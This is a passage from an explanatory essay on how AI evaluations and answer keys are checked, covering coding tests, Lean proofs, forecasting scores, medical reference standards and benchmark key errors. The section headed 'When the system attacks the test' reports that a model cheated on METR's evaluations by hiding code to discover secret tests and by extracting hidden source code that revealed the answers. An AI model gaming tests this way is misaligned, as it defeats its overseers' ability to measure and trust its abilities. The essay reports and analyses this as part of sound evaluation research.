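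The maintainers rejected a third of the work that their own projects had accepted, so it would be a mistake to treat their judgments as ground truth in this comparison. They also lacked some of the automated tools they normally use. The AI systems had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old. METR doesn't claim that the systems were incapable of writing acceptable code.

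METR also showed the maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution. This result and OpenAI's 59.4% could both be right despite the apparent conflict, because OpenAI looked at problems where strict tests would be concentrated, and METR's sample was small and came from three projects.

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) shows that code can pass its tests and still need work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be merged without changes, usually because documentation or new tests were missing. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, and METR roughly estimated that fixing each would take a person 26 minutes on average. The tasks had originally taken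 people 1.3 hours on average, so the passing code still seems to have saved much of the effort.

### When the system attacks the test

A system can also pass a test without doing the task. METR regularly estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) tried to estimate this in June for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests were. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

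METR had to decide what to do with these attempts, and its estimate depended almost entirely on the decision.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. METR's standard rule counts cheats as failures, which makes sense if the aim is to learn whether the model can do the work. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so the rule may understate its ability. Leaving the cheats out removes nearly all the evidence about some of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

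METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, because this fit both the long-run trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The inference is reasonable, but it still relies on a judgement of plausibility, now about the whole evaluation instead of a single output. All three figures also depend on METR having found the cheating, since an undetected cheat counts as a success under every rule.

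### Proofs that a program checks

Software tests try a program on a limited number of inputs, but a formal proof can cover infinitely many cases. A program can check such a proof without any information about why the theorem matters. Many mathematicians use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs.

1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean, usually with definitions from Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics.
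2. A person or an AI system writes a proof in the same language.
3. Lean's *kernel*, the part that does the checking, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from earlier results by the rules of logic.
4. Someone confirms that the formal statement means the same as the original theorem, and that the proof doesn't rely on extra axioms that its author slipped in.

An AI system can't pass the third step by sounding persuasive. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that acceptance establishes that the exact statement follows from the declared axioms and libraries, but not that the statement captures the intended problem or that the result is new.

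Suppose a mathematician wants to prove something about every number with a certain property, but mistypes the property's definition so that no number satisfies it. The claim is now trivially true, because no number can be a counterexample. Lean will correctly accept a very short proof, but the mathematician has learned nothing about the original question. This kind of mistake is called a *misformalisation*.

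The best recent figures on how often careful people make such mistakes come from Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. They spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers from a top mathematics journal into Lean by hand, writing only the statements and leaving the proofs for others to attempt. Then they reviewed every statement in depth for missing assumptions and misreadings of the paper.

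The team then had two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, audit the files. The audits found mistakes in the formalisations of 11 of the 50 papers (22%). The team fixed these before publishing the dataset, and no others were known when the paper appeared.

In another seven papers, the original theorem was false because it left out an assumption. One theorem bounds a probability from above by an expression containing the logarithm of ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is zero, and the theorem requires a positive probability to be zero or less. The mathematicians obviously meant ℓ to be at least 2, and a human reader would assume this without noticing. Lean uses the statement exactly as written, so somebody has to work out what the mathematicians meant before Lean can check it.

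The AI audits deserve more trust than an AI model's general impression of a paper, because Browning and colleagues told the models to try proving or disproving special cases of each theorem. If a model can disprove one, Lean can check the disproof, and the team also reviewed all the findings by hand. But the audits may not have found every mistake, and the models could overlook the same mistakes as the mathematicians whose work they learned from.

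FormalConjectures, a larger collection made up mainly of open problems, contained 3,604 formal statements on 2 October 2026, and its maintainers had by then merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. That is about one fix for every seven statements, though some statements may have needed several. These mistakes are especially awkward because AI systems try to solve the problems in the collection. A system that works through thousands of open problems will solve the easiest ones first, and some of those may be easy because they were stated wrongly.

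By the same date, entrants had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* statements (80%). Unless Lean or its axioms are unsound, an accepted proof rules out any translation error that would have made the statement false, but it doesn't rule out one that made the theorem easier than the original. The 80% doesn't measure the reliability of AI mathematicians in general, because entrants chose their own computing budgets, made as many attempts as they liked and could have had human help.

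### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely written by an unreleased model, on 372 problems or groups of results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative put the share published without full verification at about 50%. The two figures don't add up to 100%, perhaps because OpenAI counted some other check as full verification. By either figure, about half of the results depended on somebody reading them.

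OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI told reporters that it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae, following *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

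These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. That figure counts only manuscripts in which someone had found something to correct within the first few days, and some of the corrections were minor, so it isn't an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the results that have no Lean proof.

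Reading the output has not helped much so far. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". When she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, its answer called one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination".

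Neither reaction shows that the mathematics is wrong. A manuscript can be horrible to read and still come with a valid Lean proof. A panel of readers would then reject a correct output, which is the opposite of the error described in the previous section. If a manuscript has no Lean proof, mathematicians have to rely on refereeing, which is slow even for papers that people can follow.

A Lean proof does not establish that the written argument published with it is correct. In September, OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution,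 and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem may well be correct, but Lean has not checked the argument mathematicians would read in the paper.

The manuscripts alone also can't show how reliable the model is, because they cover only some of the thousands of questions it tackled. Suppose it attempted 5,000 and all 372 published sets of results are correct. Someone with a new question would still need to know what happened to the other 4,628. OpenAI released some data on how many tasks the model attempted. Sutherland wants it to publish the unsolved problems as well, and he is right, because checking each published proof can't correct for seeing only the successes.

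Later that month OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. It is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be "convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. Until then, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's claim, and when the proof is released they will at first have to rely on the committee's judgment.

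### Waiting for the event

Forecasts can be scored against what actually happens. The evaluator writes a question about a future event, with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. The system gives a probability before the answer exists, and after the deadline a formula computes a score from the probability and the outcome. The quality of the system's explanation doesn't affect the score.

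The usual formula is the *Brier score*. If p is the probability the system gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then

Brier score = (p − o)².

Lower scores are better. A system that gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. One that always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

This rule also rewards honesty. If the event's true chance is q, the system's expected score is

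q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The system cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. It therefore does best, on average, by reporting its actual estimate of the chance. If graders who like confident answers scored it instead, it might do better by exaggerating its confidence.

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute maintains, applies this method to language models. The benchmark keeps adding questions about events that haven't happened yet, and compares the models' forecasts with people's. Its advantage over SWE-bench is that no model can have learned the answers in training, because they don't exist yet.

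Before METR's 2025 trial of AI programming tools, economists and machine-learning researchers made almost identical predictions of how much time the tools would save. Both groups were wrong by nearly 60 percentage points, which shows why it is worth waiting for the outcome.

Forecasting still depends on human judgement in how the questions are worded. "Will OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof turn out to be correct?" is a poor forecasting question because no event on a known date will answer it. "Will the committee release the proof by the end of March?" has a clear answer, but it is mostly about the committee. Question writers tend to choose questions that will resolve soon and without dispute, and a system that forecasts those well may be worse at the vaguer, longer-term questions that people often care about more.

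The method also needs many questions, because an evaluator with only ten resolved ones can't tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. A forecaster who says 70% hasn't made a mistake if the event doesn't happen. If a perfect forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 unrelated events, anywhere from about 61 to 79 of them should happen. The range is wider if the events are related, as outcomes of the same election are.

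### Measuring what people can do

The last method suits claims about what a system enables people to do. Evaluators often test these claims by asking experts to read the system's written answers and judge how useful they would be. An expert can spot false statements this way, but the reading doesn't show whether a beginner could act on a correct answer. The beginner might lack practical skills that text can't teach, or might work around a flaw that the expert considered fatal.

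Hong and colleagues (2026) measured the result directly in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. Some participants could use language models, and the others had only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

If the two groups were about the same size, this means roughly four finishers in one group and five in the other. The trial gives no sign that the models helped novices finish, but with so few finishers it could have missed a real effect in either direction. It also tested models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show what current ones would do. Still, the trial could have counted against a system even if every expert admired its answers, which expert ratings of those answers couldn't have done.

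The researchers used their judgement to choose the tasks, decide who counted as a novice and define completion. Different choices might have produced a different result. If they had counted partial progress, for example, more people would have had some progress to record, and the comparison would have been more sensitive to small effects but a less direct test of whether anyone could finish.

### Why the specification is a better place for judgement

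All of these checks still require human decisions. Their main advantage is that people make those decisions before seeing the output. An engineer choosing tests has not yet seen the program, so how plausible it looks can't affect their judgment of whether the tests are adequate. The same is true of someone writing the rule that will resolve a forecast. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show why this matters. Because METR already had a rule for cheating, it could not choose the reading of the results it liked best and call that the standard one.

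The decision also needs to be made only once. A panel has to judge each new output, and its verdicts on an old system are little help in assessing the next one. Browning and colleagues' 50 statements, by contrast, tested every entrant and can be reused for the next ones. One bad specification does spoil every system's scores at once, as happened with the two coding benchmarks. But once someone has found the fault, an evaluator can correct it and rescore all the stored outputs by machine, which takes far less work than assembling a new panel.

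The decision can also be public. Most of the 511 fixes to FormalConjectures would have been much harder to make if outsiders had been unable to read the statements. But when everything is published, models can memorise the answers, as some did with SWE-bench solutions, so an evaluator may do better to publish the scoring rules and a few sample tasks and keep the rest private until the scoring is done. Forecast questions can all be published because nobody knows the answers yet.

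When an evaluator can write a specification like this, it is hard to justify using a panel to judge plausibility instead. Much of what people ask AI systems, such as whether a contract is enforceable or what is causing a patient's rash, can't be checked with a test or a proof, and the outcome may take years to learn. Evaluators then usually compare the system's answer with one an expert wrote beforehand, which can also be wrong.

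## How is an expert-written answer key itself checked?

In 2019, the managers of a radiology department at a large American hospital were deciding whether to adopt AI tools that read medical scans. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes 11 months of watching them evaluate five tools. Each tool had scored well against its developers' answer key, but none met the managers' expectations when they tried it at the hospital.

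| Tool | Reported score (out of 1) | Developers' answer key | Hospital's key for its own trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |
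| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist's opinion |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Mostly one radiologist's opinion |

The managers, who were radiologists, first asked how qualified the people behind each key were. They asked how those people had reached their answers only after the disappointing trials. One manager complained that the brain tumour tool's outline included half the scalp. But when the managers viewed their own expert's outline on the screen, they found patchy areas in that too, and disagreed about how they would have drawn it. Their field has several methods of outlining a tumour, which give different results.

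Lebovitz and colleagues explain the problem as a gap between *know-what* and *know-how*. Know-what is the conclusion an expert can write down as a label, such as "malignant", and know-how is what the expert does to reach it. A radiologist normally compares a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and may order more scans. In the mammogram study, the developers had radiologists read each image without the patient's earlier mammograms, so that the radiologists had the same information as the tool. One manager said this was "not even close to real practice".

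The managers therefore also compared how experts had produced the labels with how radiologists work, and asked how often two radiologists would disagree, or one radiologist would give different answers on two occasions. In the chest X-ray trial, they changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal" because they didn't want the tool to move those patients up the queue. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) advises buyers to find out how the developers made their key and compare it with the best standard in the profession.

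The hospital study is good evidence that a high score against a key may not carry over to a new setting, but weaker evidence that the keys were the reason. The brain tumour tool was trained on clean research images, and the hospital's images were messier. For the two breast tools, the developers based their keys on biopsies or follow-up, while the hospital relied mostly on one radiologist, so some of the tools' apparent mistakes may have been the radiologist's. The two articles also seem to conflict on how the mammogram key was made. The 2021 article lists biopsy results, but the 2023 article, describing what appears to be the same tool, says a panel of radiologists made the key from single images.

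Three of the five tools moved forward anyway, while the two breast tools, whose developers had the best answer keys, stalled. The managers were unhappy with how they already measured tumours and bone age, so even a flawed tool might help. The chest tool would only change the order in which radiologists saw patients.

Lebovitz and colleagues recommend validating tools on measures that better reflect experts' know-how. This is sensible if it means letting the people who write the labels use their normal records and methods. Grading a tool on whether it works the way a radiologist does would be a mistake, because a radiologist can follow every professional practice and still miss a tumour.

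### Two ways a medical standard misleads

In studies of diagnostic tests, the answer key is the *reference standard*, the method used to decide who has the disease. An *imperfect reference standard* is sometimes wrong, so it can make an accurate test look inaccurate.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. The reference standard is the diagnoses of a radiologist who catches 90 of the cancers and wrongly diagnoses 45 healthy patients. A new tool gets all 1,000 patients right. The radiologist has diagnosed 135 people with cancer and the tool agrees about only 90 of them, so it appears to miss a third of all cancers. A tool that made exactly the same mistakes as the radiologist would get a perfect score.

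*Incorporation bias* arises when the test under study helps set the standard it is judged by. Suppose a worthless test for a disease is no more accurate than a coin toss, so it is right for 100 of 200 patients. The doctors who decide the final diagnoses are sure about 160 patients, and for the other 40 they go along with the test. The test then matches the final diagnosis for 80 of the 160 and all of the 40, which makes it look 60% accurate. This can happen even if the doctors trust the test only enough to settle the hard cases with it.

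Medicine's best protection against both problems is evidence that neither the tool nor the person reading the scan had. This can come from a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample under a microscope, or from follow-up, which means waiting to see whether the disease appears. Both still involve a doctor's judgement, but they are independent checks on what the scan seemed to show.

Follow-up has to be long enough to reveal mistakes, though. One manager pointed out that it takes at least a year to find out whether a negative result for breast cancer was wrong, but the hospital's ultrasound trial followed patients for three months. Biopsy records can also miss errors, because most patients never have a biopsy. Doctors usually order one when something looks suspicious, so a cancer that looks harmless on the scan may never get into the records. If the tool also classifies it as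 harmless, a study that uses only those records will not count the miss.

### How GPQA checked its questions

People who write AI benchmarks usually check their answer keys by asking other experts to try the questions. The best-known example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023 after checking each question in several steps.

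1. A specialist who had a PhD or was studying for one wrote the question, four possible answers and an explanation of the correct one.
2. Another specialist in the field answered it, then read the explanation and suggested improvements.
3. The writer revised the question, and a second specialist answered the new version.
4. Three skilled people from other fields tried it with full access to the web. They spent more than 30 minutes on a question on average.

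The specialists chose the key's answer 65% of the time, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. The people from other fields chose it 34% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The low score of people from other fields shows that the answers are hard to look up, but not that the key is right, since a wrong key would also lower their score. The specialists' answers are better evidence for the key because they answered before seeing the writer's explanation. The increase from 65% to 74% is less convincing because it depends on specialists deciding they had been mistaken after reading an argument for the recorded answer. A good enough argument for a wrong answer could have persuaded some of them too.

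In September 2026 OpenAI reported a GPQA score of 96% for its model GPT-6 Astra, far above the specialists' score. A model can outscore the specialists because both are graded against the question writers' answers. A writer who has spent years on a narrow topic may well be right when a colleague from the same department is wrong.

Errors in the key limit what a high score can mean. Suppose the key is right on 90 of 100 questions. A system that always gave the true answer would score 90, so one that scores 96 must have matched the key on at least six of the ten questions where the key is wrong. It might have memorised the answers or learned the same misconceptions as the key's writers, and on a multiple-choice test it will match a few wrong answers by luck. Its true accuracy on these questions could be anywhere from 86% to 94%.

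A score of 96% therefore means either that the key is much more accurate than the specialists' 74% would suggest, or that the system shares many of the key's mistakes. The first explanation is probably mostly right, because a specialist working alone on an unfamiliar question can easily get it wrong. But the questions have been public since 2023, so the score alone can't rule out memorisation. It also can't show that the system is better than a chemist at chemistry, because the specialists were answering questions that other people had picked for their difficulty. And when leading systems score around 96%, the differences between them depend on a few questions, some of which may have the wrong answer in the key.

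### Mistakes in published keys

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, has had more public checking than most benchmarks. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, describes how it was built. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes and rejected questions that leading models could answer. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer and that then went to human reviewers.

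This filter keeps questions with wrong answers in the key, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail it. Suppose, for illustration, that the contributor's answer was wrong in 3% of the 70,000 attempts and no model made the same mistake. All 2,100 of those questions would pass the filter, and they would make up 16% of the 13,000 that passed. This estimate counts each attempt as a separate question, though contributors probably tried some questions more than once. Any benchmark that selects questions because AI systems fail them will accumulate its writers' mistakes.

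The human reviewers couldn't be relied on to remove errors from the answer key, because the test's makers did not expect them to verify each solution fully. Scoring wouldn't reveal the errors either, because the makers had an AI judge compare each answer with the key and told it not to attempt the problem or argue for a different answer.

In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published papers. It concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

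The Center for AI Safety and its partners report lower figures from their own checks. They had students from top American universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions, revised the exam, and then did the same with another 200. Contributors, organisers and auditors discussed each suspected mistake until they agreed. The exam's makers estimate that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of the public questions. For a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, they put the figure at about 18% with several reviewers, or 25% if a question counts as disputed when even one reviewer dissents.

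Much of the gap between 29% and 18% may come from how each team counted disagreement. The makers' argument for discussion is reasonable, since one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. But discussion also gives the question's writer a chance to persuade the others. Some answers come from contributors' own unpublished experiments, so outsiders cannot look them up. The makers also say that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, which is fair in an exam but means a system can get full marks for an answer that isn't true.

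In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts first checked each question and answer, while several AI models attempted the question eight times. For questions that seemed fixable, two expert teams independently proposed repairs, AI models suggested others, and the project's own experts chose the final version. The project kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

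In many of the 1,143 revisions, the team changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. The models' scores help estimate how many revisions mattered. On questions where the team had changed the wording or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38 points. On the exam as a whole, it rose by about 10 points. If the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 10/38 of the exam, or 26%. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models listed, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. The team excluded questions with images from these comparisons, and some of the changes only fixed notation.

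Some of the corrections are very convincing. For example, one mathematical answer was a general formula, and the team worked through small cases and found that it gave wrong values. Anyone can repeat that check without trusting the team's expertise.

Another correction is more debatable. In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. One question was about how often the drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly under 100%, because the hardware rounds numbers differently in the two steps. The revised answer is 100%, as the theory predicts. An engineer who had run the system might prefer the original answer. The team replaced practical knowledge with textbook theory, and whether that is a correction depends on what the question was meant to test.

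The revision also risks incorporation bias, because AI models helped to repair an answer key that is now used to score AI models. After the revision, Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the changed questions but only about 24% on the rest, by the same arithmetic as before. One explanation that doesn't involve bias is that some easy questions passed the exam's original filter because their listed answers were wrong. But the models' suggestions may also have shifted the new answers towards the answers models tend to give. Experts who haven't seen any model's answers could test these explanations by solving a sample of the changed questions. The team works for Alibaba, which makes two of the eight models the team tested. One of them, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, gained 8 points on the whole exam, about the same as other companies' models.

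Answer keys in mathematics can also contain many errors, even though the subject has clearer right answers than medicine. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses to test AI systems. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If all those errors had made the recorded answers wrong, a system that always answered correctly would have scored 58% on the old version. Its score would probably have been higher, since an error in a problem need not change the answer.

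GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on the 43 problems in the corrected version of the hardest tier. This is some evidence that the new key is accurate, because two independent attempts at a very hard calculation are unlikely to produce the same wrong number. The evidence would be weaker if AI systems had helped to correct the answers, or if the model had seen the answers in training.

### The answers nobody rechecks

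Auditors have limited time, so they tend to look first at questions where strong models disagree with the key. Zhai and colleagues say they may recheck a question if several strong models keep failing it, and note that agreement among models does not prove an answer correct. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also covered only problems that a strong model kept failing. This kind of audit will miss any mistake that a model and the key share, because their agreement gives nobody a reason to look again.

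Checking only the questions where a model disagrees with the key can make the model's score less accurate than it was before the audit. Suppose a key of 1,000 answers has 100 mistakes, and a model agrees with the key on 800 questions, including 40 where both are wrong. The auditors check the 200 disagreements and correct the other 60 mistakes. The model was right on 50 of those 60, so its score rises from 80% to 85%, although it answered only 81% of the questions correctly.

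| Answer key | Model's score |
|---|---|
| Original key | 80% |
| After correcting mistakes only among the disagreements | 85% |
| After correcting every mistake | 81% |

The model's reliability is 81%, so its score was one point too low under the original key and is four points too high under the partly corrected one. The original key had wrongly failed the model on 50 questions and wrongly passed it on 40, and these mistakes nearly cancelled out. The audit removed only the mistakes that lowered the score. A developer who audits a benchmark because its own system's score seems too low will tend to end up with an inflated score, even if every correction is right.

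Auditors can correct for this by also checking a random sample of the agreements. In this example, 5% of the 800 agreements are mistakes, so auditors who checked 200 would expect to find about 10. If they found 10, they could estimate that the full 800 contain about 40 mistakes, with a 95% range of roughly 16 to 64, and adjust the model's score. If they found none, they could be fairly confident that the 800 contain no more than about 12.

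The auditors should not know which group each question comes from, and should work out their own answers before they see the key's or the model's. Otherwise they will probably look harder at the disagreements and accept the agreements with little checking. This makes the audit a lot of work, because someone has to solve 200 difficult questions that appear to have nothing wrong with them. The work is easier to justify when many people will reuse the key. The audit-then-score procedure, which the next section describes, makes checking the key a regular step before scoring.

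Random sampling ensures that someone reviews some of the answers on which the model and the key agree, but the reviewer may still miss a mistake. If the auditors share errors with the key and the model, the estimate of hidden mistakes will be too low. Some of the sampled answers should therefore get a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as a calculation, an experiment or a patient's later medical record.

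## How can graders' expertise be tested without relying on other experts' opinion?

An evaluator who relies on graders, or on auditors who correct an answer key, needs to know that these people can tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual evidence is their qualifications and how much they agree with one another.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks what a layperson can do when two experts contradict each other on a question the layperson can't judge. Most people who read an AI evaluation are in a similar position. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts take each side, third parties' appraisals of the two experts, their interests and biases, and their track records.

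He treats credentials as a form of agreement. A university awards a doctorate when its examiners are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the methods and accepts the facts they think fundamental. The degree is good evidence of expertise if the examiners were right about the subject. But it can't reassure someone who doubts the field's judgement, because the examiners relied on that judgement to award it.

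Goldman uses probability to show when a second expert's agreement adds anything. Suppose one expert accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Her acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by three, so a claim that started at even odds now has a 75% chance of being true. An equally good expert who reaches the same verdict separately multiplies the odds by three again, which makes 90%. In general, the second expert's agreement multiplies the odds by

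P(second accepts, given that the first accepts and the claim is true) / P(second accepts, given that the first accepts and the claim is false).

If a second expert copies the first, he agrees with her whether she is right or wrong, so his agreement adds no evidence that she is right. His agreement also adds nothing if he follows her only 80% of the time, as long as he is no more likely to follow her when she is right than when she is wrong. A common teacher can create this kind of dependence between two graders who have never met, and Goldman thinks such indirect influence is extremely common among people in the same field.

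In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but objects that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that his examples are unconvincing. An evaluator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the ratio can be measured wherever the correct verdicts are known. Suppose two graders mark 100 outputs, of which 70 are correct.

| Outputs | Grader A | Grader B | Verdicts |
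|---|---|---|---|
| 65 correct | Accepts | Accepts | Right |
| 5 correct | Rejects | Rejects | Wrong |
| 15 wrong | Rejects | Rejects | Right |
| 15 wrong | Accepts | Accepts | Wrong |

Graders A and B agree on every output and are wrong on a fifth of them, so B's verdict adds no information to A's. The evaluator would see perfect agreement and an approval rate of 80% for a system that is right 70% of the time.

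Giving every grader's vote the same weight also assumes that apparent differences between experts come from chance and are not lasting. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) call this the Random Expert Hypothesis in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*. An evaluator with enough questions with known answers can test it on a panel by splitting the questions in half and checking whether the graders who do best on one half also do best on the other.

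Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a layperson's best evidence of expertise. A layperson can check an expert's past answers without becoming an expert. For example, few people in 2000 could judge a prediction that there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to. Goldman admits that track records are often unavailable to laypeople, since a juror can't leave the courtroom to collect one. But evaluators can create a track record by giving graders test items.

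### What experience teaches a grader

People also often trust graders because of their long experience. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when experience justifies that trust. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had spent much of his on experiments in which intuition failed. They expected to disagree, but both concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is predictable enough and the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether their intuition is right.

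Their examples include nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could recognise life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Kahneman, by contrast, interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he could foresee how each of them would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt the same confidence in his insight. He named this the *illusion of validity*.

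When a person grades AI outputs, the environment is predictable if some visible feature of an output correlates with its being correct. The grader can learn which feature does so only by finding out later which verdicts were right. A programmer who reviews code for her own company's product finds out about her mistakes when the product breaks, but a freelancer who marks a chatbot's essays may never hear whether any verdict was right. If he hears only whether he agreed with the majority, he will get better at predicting the majority's verdicts.

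AI systems also change faster than most things people become experts in. Wen and colleagues' model, once trained for approval, would have badly misled a grader who had learned from the original version that a program that passed a few tests was sound. Years of daily chatbot use therefore meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions only if the user regularly found out which answers were wrong and the system's mistakes still look much as they did then.

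### Consistency on repeated items

One measure of expertise needs neither an answer key nor a second expert. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, argue that experts must give different judgements of different cases and similar judgements of similar cases. Their Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index combines the two:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency.

In a simple version, graders mark each output twice, with enough time and other work in between that they forget the first mark. Discrimination is the variance of the average marks across outputs, and inconsistency is the average variance between each output's two marks. In this invented example, three graders mark four outputs from 0 to 10.

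| Grader | Output 1 (correct) | Output 2 (correct) | Output 3 (wrong) | Output 4 (wrong) | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9, 8 | 8, 9 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 28.5 |
| Ben | 9, 5 | 6, 9 | 5, 2 | 1, 4 | 1.2 |
| Cara | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 8, 7 | 9, 8 | 28.5 |

Ana's average marks are 8.5, 8.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which have a variance of 14.25. Her two marks for each output always differ by one point, which gives a variance of 0.5, so her index is 14.25 / 0.5 = 28.5. Cara has the same index although she marks the wrong outputs above the correct ones, perhaps because she likes long, confident answers and the wrong ones happened to fit that description. Ben's average marks rank the correct outputs highest, but his index is tiny. A program that graded outputs by counting their words would beat all three with an infinite index, because it would give the same output the same mark every time.

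A high index is therefore no evidence that a grader is right. A low one is more useful, because a grader who accepts an output and later rejects it must have been wrong once. Someone who reverses 20% of their verdicts must have an error rate of at least 10%, averaged over the two occasions. Inconsistency can seriously reduce accuracy. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and the researcher built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians' judgements were very noisy.

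Weiss and Shanteau demonstrated the index with two studies in which it separated experts from non-experts. But in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios, and found no significant difference between the groups' scores on the index. Flight experience made no difference either. The index may not be sensitive enough for this task, or flying may not teach people much about judging weather risk. The index alone can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't compare the ratings with the true risks.

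### Hidden items with known answers

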